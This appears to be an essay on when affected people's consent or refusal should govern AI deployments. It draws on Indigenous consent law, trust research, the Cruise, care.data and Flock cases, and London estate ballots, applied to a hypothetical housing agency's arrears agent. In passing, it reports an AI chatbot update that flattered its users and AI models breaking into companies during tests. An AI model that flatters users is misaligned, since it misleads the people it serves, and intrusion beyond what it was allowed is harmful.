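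Defenders of aggregation reply that the number of people must matter, because societies accept serious harm to a few for the convenience of many. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross used the example of speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, yet most people don't think a government must impose one regardless of the inconvenience. A strict rule against adding up small benefits might prohibit many ordinary public services.

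Alex Voorhoeve proposed a compromise in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), under which claims can be added together only if they are serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. A £30 saving per tenant would not count against the loss of a home, however many tenants benefited. Heating restored a week earlier in winter might count, if savings from the agent paid for the repairs.

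Contractualism doesn't automatically support the 800 tenants who refuse, because keeping the officers in charge also harms people. At the error rates in the invented survey question, the agent would send 12 mistaken notices per 1,000 cases and officers would send 18. A tenant wrongly pursued by an officer may have just as strong a complaint as one wrongly pursued by the agent. Tenants could still object that nobody reads the file. The agency has to read the tenants' reasons to judge how strong their complaints are, because the vote shows only how many refuse.

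### Free, prior and informed consent

International standards on Indigenous peoples include a highly developed protection against being outvoted. Global CSR Monitor's *Free, Prior and Informed Consent of Indigenous Peoples* quotes the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, under which states must consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain their free and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their lands. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Indigenous and Tribal Peoples’ Rights*, consultation has the same purpose under Convention 169, a treaty of the International Labour Organization.

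*Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, traces the standard to peoples' right to self-determination and to the ban on racial discrimination. "Free" means that there is no coercion or manipulation and that a people can decide how the consultation should work. "Prior" means before any decision to go ahead, and as early as possible in the planning. "Informed" means that people receive accurate information in a form and language they understand. They must also be able to consent separately to each phase of a project, rather than only once at the start.

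The right is collective because it protects things that a people holds in common, such as land, culture and its own institutions. Individual members can't exercise it by themselves. If they could, a company might win over members one at a time until the community had lost control of its land.

When a group consents collectively, some of its members may still object. The Expert Mechanism leaves such disagreements to the group's own laws and institutions, but calls for particular attention to the rights of women, elders, children and disabled people.

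The main dispute over free, prior and informed consent is whether it gives Indigenous peoples a veto. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples requires states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, which can describe either a goal or a condition. Canada did not endorse the declaration at first, partly because it feared a veto. In *Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples*, James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, described good-faith consultations "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". Torys' *The Principles of Free, Prior and Informed Consent* (2016) reports the special rapporteur's view that the duty to consult should not be regarded as a "veto power".

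Governments can use that view to give themselves the final decision. In 2010, Peru's executive cited it when proposing to amend a consultation law so that the government would prevail if talks failed, according to a response by the UN Special Rapporteur (2010).

A middle position is that the need for consent depends on how serious the harm would be. Human Rights and Drug Policy's *Obligations Arising from the Human Rights of Particular Groups* treats consent as a requirement when a project would significantly affect rights essential to a group's survival as a distinct people. The Expert Mechanism similarly describes a sliding scale, with consent necessary when the direct effect on people's lives or land is likely to be significant. It considers the argument about vetoes unhelpful, but warns that a state that proceeds after a refusal enters "a legal grey area" and may face court challenges.

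National courts may give the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP) less force. In October 2026, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal ruled on Kebaowek First Nation's challenge to a nuclear waste site. It held that Parliament must work with Indigenous peoples to resolve conflicts between the declaration and Canadian law. Mach (2026) notes in *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* that the ruling seems to depart from a 2024 Supreme Court decision. By mid-November Kebaowek had turned to the Supreme Court, according to a news round-up by First Peoples Law (2026).

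Tenants in arrears are not a people with a right to self-determination, so a landlord should never claim to have their free, prior and informed consent. The sliding scale is still a useful model, because it gives people more say as the possible harm to them increases.

### Objections no vote should override

The special rapporteur Albert Barume has described the purpose of consent as safeguarding other rights, according to ICT's *Indigenous leaders at UNPFII underscore the need for genuine consent*. Those rights also limit what a majority can approve. The Expert Mechanism points out that some, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. A state may limit other rights after people refuse consent only if it can prove that the limit is necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and commercial gain is not a sufficient reason.

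The housing agency should refer objections about rights, discrimination, or severe or irreversible harm to someone who can examine the evidence. A vote can settle objections about convenience or preference.

| Objection | Who should decide | What should follow if the objection is justified |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skips a warning that the law requires | A court or regulator | The agency stops the agent and withdraws the notices |
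| The agent treats disabled tenants worse than others with similar debts | An independent reviewer with access to the records, subject to appeal in court | The agency stops the agent and reviews every affected case |
| Proceedings would put a seriously ill tenant in danger | A trained officer, subject to outside review | The agency takes her case away from the agent |
| Tenants would rather receive letters written by a person | The tenants, by vote | If outvoted, they get an explanation and an officer they can contact |
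| Booking repairs by phone would take slightly longer | The tenants, by vote | If outvoted, they get a maximum waiting time and a way to complain |

An allegation of discrimination alone shouldn't stop the agent permanently, because any tenant could then block the plan by making one. But the agency should pause the agent for the affected cases if the allegation is credible and the harm would be hard to undo.

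Proceedings started by officers can also end in eviction, so the reviewer should ask whether the agent makes eviction more likely or mistakes harder to correct. The 50 tenants whose benefits always arrive late have an objection of this kind. Their payment records would show whether it is justified, and the agency could fix the problem by telling the agent to wait a week. It shouldn't matter that these tenants are only 5% of those in arrears.

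A vote in favour can't waive these protections either. If 900 of 1,000 tenants in arrears accept the agent, the other 100 keep their right to a lawful notice.

### What made people willing to abide by a decision

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to treat a decision as legitimate after it goes against them. This is weaker than ordinary consent.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing about other people's experiences would make participants more willing to accept a decision they had voted against. The 181 participants, recruited online in the United States, voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and having companies strongly favour domestic applicants. However they voted, they then saw a simulated decision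 that went against them.

The experiment had four conditions:

| Condition | Participants |
|---|---|
| AI interview and visualisation | 42 |
| AI interview only | 48 |
| Visualisation only | 44 |
| Neither | 47 |

An AI system interviewed people aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on the three topics. The visualisation showed other interviewees arranged by their predicted support for a proposal and the relevance of their experiences. Participants had to open three profiles from across the range of opinion, each with excerpts to read and recordings of the interviewee to listen to.

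Among people who had not taken the interview, the visualisation raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was reached by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34, with a 90% interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so the true effect could be very small. Participants' support for the policies did not measurably change, which suggests that people can become more willing to abide by a decision without coming to agree with it.

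The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly change their willingness to abide by the decision. It also weakened the visualisation's effect on trust by 0.53, leaving a gain of about 0.18. The researchers suggest that interviewed participants may have felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. Consulting people at length could therefore make them more upset when their advice is not followed.

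In 22 follow-up interviews, participants' willingness to comply with a decision depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. Some did not consider a bare majority reason enough. Others saw abiding by the result as a civic duty, and one would comply but keep the right to protest.

The housing agency should be cautious about these results. Nobody in the experiment had to live with the outcome, while a tenant might lose her home. The comparison group received almost no explanation, and the design can't separate the effects of the voices, the vote totals and the personal stories. The interviewed participants had to return for a second session a week later, while the researchers recruited new people for the other two conditions, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

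The researchers also selected the profiles so that overall support appeared to match the staged result. That was useful for an experiment, but an agency that did the same would be deceiving its tenants. It could instead publish the vote for each group, let willing tenants explain their views anonymously, and answer the main objections. Greater trust would not make a mistaken notice less harmful, so the agency should also say how to challenge a notice and what would make it withdraw the agent.

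### When people can opt out individually

Individual opt-out works best when an organisation can treat one person differently without changing much for anyone else. Calls and messages usually meet this condition, because an officer can phone or write to a tenant who refuses to deal with the agent. The AI-voiced calls covered by the American consent rule are one example.

The agency could let a tenant choose to have an officer handle her case instead of the agent. If all 800 refusing tenants chose an officer, officers would keep 80% of the caseload, and the agency would lose most of its expected savings. The agency would also have to make the choice a real one, because a three-month wait for an officer, or a rule that treats opting out as a sign of bad faith, would pressure tenants to accept the agent.

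If 600 of the 1,000 tenants in arrears ignored a letter about the agent, the agency would treat them all as willing under an opt-out system. That may be reasonable for a repair reminder, but in arrears proceedings the agency should use the agent only for tenants who have said yes.

Shared records and queues make individual choices harder to respect. If two people hold a tenancy together and only one opts out, the agent can't read the rent account for one without reading it for the other. A tenant can refuse to chat with the agent about a repair, but if the agent manages the whole repair queue, it will still affect how long she waits.

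Objections are even harder to accommodate in public spaces. An agent that monitors cameras in a stairwell observes everyone who passes, including visitors who have never dealt with the agency. It would have to recognise a person in order to ignore her, so respecting her refusal could require more surveillance. Residents would have to decide about such a system together, with limits that protect people who voted against it, such as a ban on using the footage in arrears cases.

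## Why does acceptance collapse after it has been given?

Acceptance tends to collapse when people discover that an operator hid something from them, or let a technology be used for a purpose they had not agreed to. An accident can start the collapse, but the operator's response often matters as much. Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco, the care.data programme in England and Flock's licence-plate cameras in American cities all broadly fit this pattern. None of these operators had measured acceptance beforehand. Each lost a permit, a programme or a contract, which is only indirect evidence of what affected people thought.

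### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Moffat and Zhang found that people's acceptance of a mine depends heavily on their trust in the company, so anything that destroys trust quickly threatens acceptance. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He gave 103 university students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant in their community and asked how strongly each would raise or lower their trust in its management. Bad news had far more effect than good news. The good news that raised trust most was that a board of local citizens had gained legal authority to shut the plant.

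The students were guessing how they would react, and the good and bad events they rated were not matched in size. Falsified safety records, for example, are a bigger event than a well-run open day. But good and bad events are mismatched in the same way in real life. If the hypothetical housing agency's AI agent sends 494 correct notices and 6 mistaken ones, only the 6 mistaken ones will become news.

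Later research found that the effect depends on what people already think. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again outweighed good news overall, but most British people already opposed such food. Participants with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news counted for more only among people in the middle. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, similarly found in two surveys about the nuclear and food industries that people who distrusted an industry at the start trusted it less after good news as well as bad.

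A mistaken notice will confirm what hostile tenants already believed, and loyal tenants may forgive it. Undecided tenants are the most likely to change their minds, and a few of them can be enough to stop the agent's expansion. If 640 of the 1,000 tenants in arrears accept the agent and the threshold is 60%, acceptance falls below the threshold once 41 of those 640 withdraw it.

### Cruise in San Francisco

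On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had logged 55 reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

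On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met the department the next day. The department said that they did not disclose the dragging and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably stopped officials from seeing all of it. It also found that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

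Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road-safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine over a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

Cruise might not have survived even if it had been candid. The department gave two grounds for the suspension, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, and either might have been enough. A car that drives off with a person underneath it has a serious fault, even if its maker reports the incident honestly. The incomplete disclosure also made everything else Cruise said about safety harder to believe. Waymo ran similar cars on the same streets, kept its permits and went on expanding, so officials had not turned against driverless cars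 in general.

San Francisco as a whole also never accepted the expansion. A state commission approved it over the city's objections, so Cruise had legal permission but little goodwill when the accident happened.

### care.data in England

Shah argued that care.data, the plan to link family doctors' records with hospital data, failed because its promoters had not engaged the public. The dates support this explanation, but also show that the promoters broke promises.

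In January 2014 NHS England began sending leaflets to about 26 million households about care.data, a programme to collect GP records in a national database. NHS England would include patients' records unless the patients objected, so it treated silence as acceptance. A BBC poll in February found that fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving the leaflet. On 18 February, after protests from doctors' organisations and privacy campaigners, NHS England postponed the start from spring to autumn.

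Days later, newspapers reported that an NHS body had supplied hospital data on 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, which used it to study insurance pricing. The news came after care.data had been postponed and concerned older hospital data released under different arrangements, although it is often remembered as the scandal that ended the programme. It hurt the programme because it gave people a concrete example of a use they had not expected.

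The operator then broke its promise. In 2015 the NHS's data centre admitted that it had not acted on about 700,000 people's requests to stop passing on their records. The failure was partly technical, because applying the requests as written could have stopped some patients from being invited to cancer screening. The NHS closed the programme in July 2016 without having extracted any family doctors' records for it.

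The new system never ran, so it caused no accident and harmed no patient. NHS England had assumed that the trust people placed in their own doctors would cover a national database, and people withdrew that trust.

### Flock's licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars, along with AI software that lets police search for a vehicle by its plate, make or colour. Police can also search other towns' cameras, so a town that buys a few cameras joins a national network. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies have contracts with the company.

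The trigger was news about who was searching the license plate data. Illinois passed a law in 2023 against sharing this data with police investigating undocumented immigrants or out-of-state abortions, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). In August 2025 the state's Secretary of State announced that Flock had given U.S. Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that the company had federal contracts. On 25 August, in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), he admitted to "limited pilots" with two federal agencies and to inaccurate public statements, and said the company had paused the pilots. *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) reports that Flock conceded its compliance protocols had been too weak but disputed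 that it had broken the law.

Flock then took federal agencies out of its statewide and national searches and added filters to block searches about immigration where state law forbids them. But in October, Langley emailed customers that Flock and the police were under "coordinated attack" from activists. The police chief of Staunton, Virginia, wrote back that local people asking questions was "democracy in action", and days later the city announced that it was ending its contract.

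Tighter controls did not save contracts elsewhere. Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, left the national and statewide networks, shared data with only two local agencies and kept it for 14 days instead of 30. The council still voted to end the contract. The mayor had hoped more safeguards would be enough, but told NPR she came to see that residents had lost trust in Flock. In Santa Cruz, California, a councillor pointed out that an officer could get around the new controls by choosing a more "palatable" reason for a search from the menu. The city ended its contract on 13 January 2026, less than two years after it began.

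The Mountain View Voice (2026) reports that its records request led police in Mountain View, California, to discover that a national search setting on their cameras had been on from August to November 2024. According to the police chief, Flock had turned it on without telling the department. Berkeley PAB (2026), the police oversight board of another Californian city, adds that a statewide setting had been on for 29 of Mountain View's 30 cameras since they were installed, which allowed about 600,000 unauthorised searches by more than 250 agencies. The chief lost confidence in Flock, although he still thought the cameras had helped solve crimes. He shut down all 30 on 2 February, and the council ended the contract three weeks later.

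The cancellations then multiplied. Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, has counted cancellations in 214 cities and counties since 2021, including 165 in the first eight months of 2026 and 90 in August alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* states that the count includes suspensions and contracts that customers chose not to renew, and that its dates are approximate.

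"Collapse" is too strong for the company as a whole. Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products, so 214 departures amount to about 4%. A spokesperson said new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. If those non-renewals included all 165 losses, Flock would have gained about 1,650 cities in eight months, so it was probably counting fewer losses than Secure Justice. In December Flock cut 391 jobs, or 28% of its staff, after growing more slowly than it expected, though ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) notes that the company did not name police misuse of its cameras as a reason.

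### A dam in Georgia

Some of these causes also seem to operate outside technology, as in the case of the Khudoni dam in north-western Georgia. Soviet builders started the dam in 1979 and stopped a decade later amid protests. A later Georgian government revived it with a private developer, although it would flood the village of Khaishi. In *How a large project was halted*, Jijelava and Vanclay (2018) used Thomson and Boutilier's model of legitimacy, credibility and trust, and attributed the project's failure to the lack of a social licence.

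According to Bankwatch, a network that campaigns against the dam, the developer was registered in the British Virgin Islands and did not disclose its owners or the source of its money. Bankwatch also says the government and the company changed the terms of their agreement several times. One of its campaigners attended the public hearing in Khaishi and called it "below any imaginable standard" (Bankwatch). Residents eventually declared that they would block construction (Bankwatch). The account of the hearing is an opponent's, but the undisclosed owners and changing terms are matters of record that the developer could have corrected.

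Khudoni involved secrecy and shifting terms, as the other cases did, but the residents had never accepted the project, so the case can't show how acceptance collapses. It suggests that concealment can prevent acceptance as well as end it.

### Which causes do the cases support?

| Cause | Where it appears | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or error | Cruise; mistaken alerts from Flock's cameras | Can start a collapse, but care.data failed without one |
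| Concealment or incomplete disclosure | Cruise, Flock, Khudoni | Strong, though hard to separate from the thing concealed |
| Use for a new purpose | Flock, and the fear of it in care.data | Strong |
| Unkept promises | care.data's opt-outs; Flock's data controls | Moderate, since some of the failures came to light after opposition had begun |
| Change of operator | Khudoni, which passed from the state to a company | Weak, because villagers objected under both |

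Concealment may look more decisive in hindsight than it was, because investigators search failed projects for secrets and seldom search successful ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 operators hide something important and 30 of them lose acceptance, as do 14 of the 700 who hide nothing. Concealment would then appear in 30 of the 44 collapses, or 68%, and operators who hid something would be five times as likely to lose acceptance. Yet 90% of them would have kept it. Self-interest therefore can't be relied on to keep an operator candid, and somebody outside it needs access to the records.

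Acceptance can also collapse because of events the operator doesn't control. Flock's cameras worked much the same way in 2026 as in 2024, but federal immigration enforcement had become far more aggressive, so the same data seemed more dangerous. Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, connects some cancellations to a Super Bowl advertisement by Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, though Flock had no part in it.

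### Rules for an agent's acceptance

These cases suggest that an agency should write down exactly what people have accepted, and when that acceptance ends. For the invented housing agency, the record might read:

> Tenants have accepted one new power for the agent, which may send the first formal notice to a tenant who is at least two months behind on rent. It may use rent and payment records only for this, and the agency may share those records only with a court. This acceptance ends twelve months after the vote unless tenants renew it, and any event on the attached list can suspend or end it sooner. When it stops, the agency will remove the power the same day, and officers will take over every open case.

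The record should have a version number and name the agent version the agency tested. Updates within the limits need only new tests, but using the same payment records to pick tenants for a fraud investigation would need a new vote, even if the software had not changed. In Flock's case, the data's purpose and audience changed while the cameras stayed where they were.

Acceptance needs to expire partly because the affected population changes. If 40% of the tenants in arrears clear their debts each year and others take their place, then after one year 400 of the 1,000 people the agent can act against will never have had a say. After two years the figure is about 640, if those who leave are a random selection. *Conceptualizing Company Response to Community Protest* advises companies to maintain a community's support throughout a project. An expiry date makes the agency responsible for showing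 that it still has that support, because the agent loses its power if the agency does not ask again.

Some events should reopen the question before then:

| Event | What the agency does at once | When tenants vote again |
|---|---|---|
| The agent seriously harms someone | Suspends the power | If a reviewer finds that the fault changes the risk tenants accepted |
| Tenants learn that the agency gave them false or incomplete information | Suspends the power | Always, because they accepted a different plan |
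| The agency wants a new purpose, new data or a new recipient for the data | Keeps the new use switched off | Before the new use starts |
| Another company takes over the agent | Tells tenants and repeats the tests | If any of the limits change |
| The agency breaks a promise, such as access to an officer | Fixes it within two weeks or suspends the power | If the agency can't keep the promise |

The independent body that commissions the survey should decide whether an event has happened. The agency could call a serious failure minor if the decision were its own, and a few determined opponents could keep the agent suspended forever if any complaint could force a vote. Los Angeles adopted a modest rule of this kind in July 2026, when its Board of Police Commissioners decided that any new contract for plate readers would need public input and a commission vote, as The Record's *Where the backlash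 against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports. The same month, the city's police department said it would not renew its Flock contract, after an audit alleged that in two months police had investigated 161 owners of cars that Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen.

Suppose that four months after the tenants' vote, a bank delays a batch of benefit payments, and the agent sends notices to 40 tenants who would otherwise have paid on time. That day, the agency removes the agent's power to send notices. It then writes to all 1,000 tenants in arrears, not just the 40, and starts with the worst fact, perhaps that two people have already borrowed money at high interest to pay. Cruise's staff relied on a video to convey the worst fact, and the officials missed it. If the agency instead writes that "a technical issue affected a small number of accounts" and a newspaper finds out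 about the two loans, the agency will need a new vote because it deceived the tenants, whereas a reviewer could have dealt with the original error.

The housing agency also has to be able to stop the agent itself. In *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026), a motoring journalist recounts how Plymouth, where he lived, cancelled its contract after Flock's cameras wrongly flagged him. A month later the company still would not say when it would remove the hardware, so the police chief unplugged it. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* (Hughes, 2026) reports that other police departments have had to do the same. The housing agency should therefore control the agent's login to the case system, so that it can revoke access without the supplier's help. It should rehearse this before the launch, with officers taking over the live cases for a day. Shutting off a system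 cannot undo searches already made, such as Mountain View's 600,000, so limits on sharing data have to be in place from the start.

### Early warning from individual reports

Most of these operators, or their customers, learned of the problem from journalists, campaigners or other agencies. A housing agency could learn of problems sooner by collecting tenants' reports and looking for patterns. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for AI. People affected by an AI system, whether or not they have used it, can report bad experiences to an administrator, who pools the reports over time. Certain patterns lead to action agreed in advance. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

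Pooling reports matters as much as collecting them. The American consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole. By contrast, analysts search the American vaccine reporting system for side effects that people report unusually often. They used its reports to show that heart inflammation after covid vaccination was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that splitting the reports by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

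The agency could split its reports in the same way. Suppose it receives 30 reports of mistaken notices in a year, and 12 come from the 50 tenants whose benefits always arrive after the rent is due. That is 24% of those tenants, compared with about 2% of the other 950. Each of the 12 reports might look like bad luck on its own, but together they point to a fault the agency can fix.

The greatest weakness of relying on complaints is that some wronged tenants don't report mistakes. Suppose the agent opens 100 cases a month and makes 12 mistakes per 1,000 cases, as in its test, so the agency expects 1.2 mistakes a month. If the agency investigates whenever it receives four or more reports in a month, and every wronged tenant reports, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 30 months. If mistakes triple to 3.6 a month, the agency will investigate in nearly half of all months.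 But if only one in three wronged tenants reports, the tripled error rate will produce 1.2 reports a month, the number the agency expected from an agent that was working properly.

The tenants who stay silent in surveys may not report mistakes either, and some won't know that a notice was wrong. Some of the companies that AI models broke into during tests in 2026 had likewise noticed nothing. Public outcry can't replace tenants' reports, because it favours problems that are widespread and easy to show. In April 2025, about a week after complaints spread online, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, but Dai and colleagues point out that a fault affecting a small group might never attract such attention. The agency therefore needs to look for unreported mistakes. An outside adviser could check 50 randomly chosen notices each month and telephone some of the tenants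 who received them.

Organised complaints cause the opposite problem, because thirty opponents could file the same report in one afternoon, or an AI program could write hundreds. The administrator can match each report to a notice and count each notice once. It shouldn't discard reports just because they look alike, since a tenants' association that helps frightened people fill in the form will also produce similar reports, and they may all be true. Checking a random sample against the rent records would show whether a campaign's reports were true.

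The agency also has a reason to ignore what it finds, so the tenants' legal charity would be a better administrator. The charity would need access to the agent's records and the authority to suspend the agent's new power while it investigates. A rise in reports can justify that suspension, but a month without reports shouldn't count as renewed acceptance, because the agency would again be treating the tenants' silence as agreement.

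## Should affected people's refusal be able to stop a deployment?

If an AI agent could seriously harm the people it affects, their refusal should stop its expansion unless an independent public body finds strong reasons to override them. For less dangerous agents, it is enough to seek affected people's advice or answer their objections publicly. A full veto makes sense in few cases.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from London housing. Since July 2018, social landlords that want City Hall funding for large redevelopment schemes have had to win a ballot of residents before demolishing homes. The ballots are a working example, outside AI, of making a project's funding depend on the consent of the people it affects.

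### The case for a binding refusal

In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a "Right to AI", under which the people an AI system affects would help decide its aims, its data and how much risk is acceptable. Unlike rights to an explanation or a correction, which mostly let one person question one output, this "power right", as they call it, would let people shape the system itself.

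Their democratic argument resembles the all-affected principle. They also argue that people have a claim on AI because they produced the data behind it. That argument is weak for the hypothetical housing agency, since a landlord needs rent records whether or not it uses an AI agent.

IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) argues on human-rights grounds that companies should treat affected people as "rights-holders" rather than "stakeholders". A company can decide that its own interests outweigh a stakeholder's, but it has obligations to a rights-holder whatever its other interests are.

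Neither argument leads directly to a veto. IHRB recommends enforceable agreements between companies and communities, but admits that these depend on how much bargaining power a community has. Mushkani and colleagues would start with local councils that only advise but might later gain the power to decide. A right to refuse needs further support, which the tenants have because eviction is severe and they have no other landlord to turn to.

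Affected people may also notice harms that tests miss. Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Slimme Check ("Smart Check") to help staff choose which welfare applications to investigate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city consulted a panel of up to 15 residents and interest-group representatives, who advised it in March 2022 to stop. They objected that the algorithm treated year of birth as a risk factor for fraud and processed a lot of personal data to catch a small share of irregular applications.

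The developers removed some variables and ran a pilot anyway in 2023. The algorithm produced fewer false positives than the old method, but the city couldn't tell whether it discriminated. The politician in charge ended the project that November, 20 months after the panel's advice.

Both sides can use this case. The panel found real faults, and an outside researcher later also advised the city to stop. But a binding refusal in 2022 would have prevented the pilot that produced the evidence on false positives.

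The people who run an organisation are also bad at guessing what affected people would accept. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting longer, for example eight weeks, for a human to decide a welfare claim and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of the AI than non-recipients, who overestimated how much recipients would trust it even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A right of appeal to a human raised trust only slightly, so the agency can't assume that adding one would persuade tenants to accept the AI.

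Without the power to refuse a deployment, people usually have to fight a system that is already running. In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Moharana and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, most of them after deployment. The researchers chose cases that were well documented publicly, so 24 in 40 is not a general success rate. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care, and one of them wrote asking the state to turn it off and go back to human assessments. The state abandoned it three years later, after a court had ruled against it. The case shows how much harm a system can do while the people who object have no power to stop it.

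### How London's ballots work

The Mayor of London's *MD2316 Funding condition to require resident ballots* applies to schemes that demolish homes on a social housing estate and build at least 150 new ones. Eligible residents aged 16 or over can vote, including those whose own homes would stay. They vote yes or no on a written "Landlord Offer", and an independent body runs the ballot. If a landlord departs materially from its offer, the Greater London Authority, which the Mayor heads, may cancel or recover the scheme's funding.

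The GLA's *Estate regeneration projects where residents voted in favour of regeneration* (2026) lists 38 successful ballots up to the end of 2025. It leaves out refusals, which landlords don't have to report. One of the 38 is Juniper Crescent in Camden, where residents voted yes in December 2022. They had earlier voted no by 91 to 68, according to Estate Watch's *Ballots*, a campaigners' guide to the system.

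### Objections and replies

A refusal by a small group can deny large benefits to many others. If the invented agency's agent would save £300,000 a year, 401 tenants in arrears could deprive 10,000 tenants of that money. Robert Jenrick, then the housing secretary, made a similar complaint when he told the Mayor of London that the "onerous" ballot requirement was "jeopardising housing delivery", Inside Housing reported. In the London borough figures given in the same article, turnout averaged 81% and support averaged 80%, so residents were rarely using the ballots to block new homes. The objection still applies when people do refuse. An override can answer it, if it is available when a refusal would seriously harm other people and not merely cost them money.

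Critics also doubt that ordinary people can judge an unfamiliar system. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026), in *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, reply that people can handle technical questions if they have time, information and support. They cite an assembly in New York where residents discussed the reuse of data during the covid pandemic. But Chwalisz runs an institute that promotes such assemblies, and their account doesn't compare residents' judgements with anyone else's. A better reply is that a gate doesn't require tenants to do the evaluators' job. A tenant can know whether she wants somebody to read her file before the agency takes her to court, even if she doesn't understand language models. Mushkani and colleagues suggest a similar division for medicine and aviation, with communities setting the aims and specialists settling the technical details.

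Organised groups might capture the process, and in London's estate ballots the best-organised group was often the landlord. Estate Watch reports that Haringey Council spent £350,000 campaigning for a yes vote on the Love Lane estate, while opponents had no funding. Most eligible voters were temporary tenants, who outnumbered secure tenants by 226 to 43, and the council had offered them secure tenancies if the scheme went ahead. The London Assembly's *Estate resident ballots* lists other faults, including no spending limits, landlords' access to turnout data and no complaints process.

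Opponents can organise too, but a secret vote of all 1,000 tenants in arrears is much harder for an organised group to dominate than a public meeting. The housing agency should cap spending on both sides, pay for an opposing statement and keep its staff from learning who has voted. It should also fix the list of voters on the day it announces the plan, because otherwise it could exclude its most hostile tenants by transferring their debts to an outside collector before the vote.

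Delay can favour less careful competitors. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, illustrate the problem with a simple model of military AI. Each organisation chooses a level of restraint, *r*, between 0 and 1, while its competitors' average restraint is *a*. With the paper's default numbers, its payoff is:

> 0.8 × (1 − *r*) × *a* + 0.3 × *r* − 0.6 × *r*²

The first term is what the organisation gains by being less careful than its rivals, the second is the benefit to its reputation, and the third is what it loses through restraint. Its best level of restraint is (0.3 − 0.8*a*) ÷ 1.2, or zero if that is negative. If rivals show no restraint, it chooses 0.25. If they choose 0.3, it chooses only 0.05, because careful rivals leave more business to take. When every organisation reasons this way, they all settle at 0.15.

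Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a veto has to bind everyone. Their model can't show that this would work, because it assumes that organisations under a veto show as much restraint as the rule demands. But it explains why a veto adopted voluntarily by one AI company would be fragile. This objection to voluntary vetoes is weaker for a landlord, because tenants in arrears can't move to a rival that automates faster.

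A company may also move elsewhere, which is a serious threat when a town negotiates over a data centre. A landlord can't take its tenants to another city, but it can look for a way around the rule. Estate Watch names several London schemes that avoided a ballot by going without the Mayor's funding, including Ebury Bridge, Church Street and Alton. All three now appear on the GLA's list of successful ballots, so their landlords seem to have held votes to get the funding. A landlord that didn't need it could still have skipped the vote. A rule that lets tenants refuse AI agents should therefore cover every landlord in its area, along with any contractor that collects debts for them.

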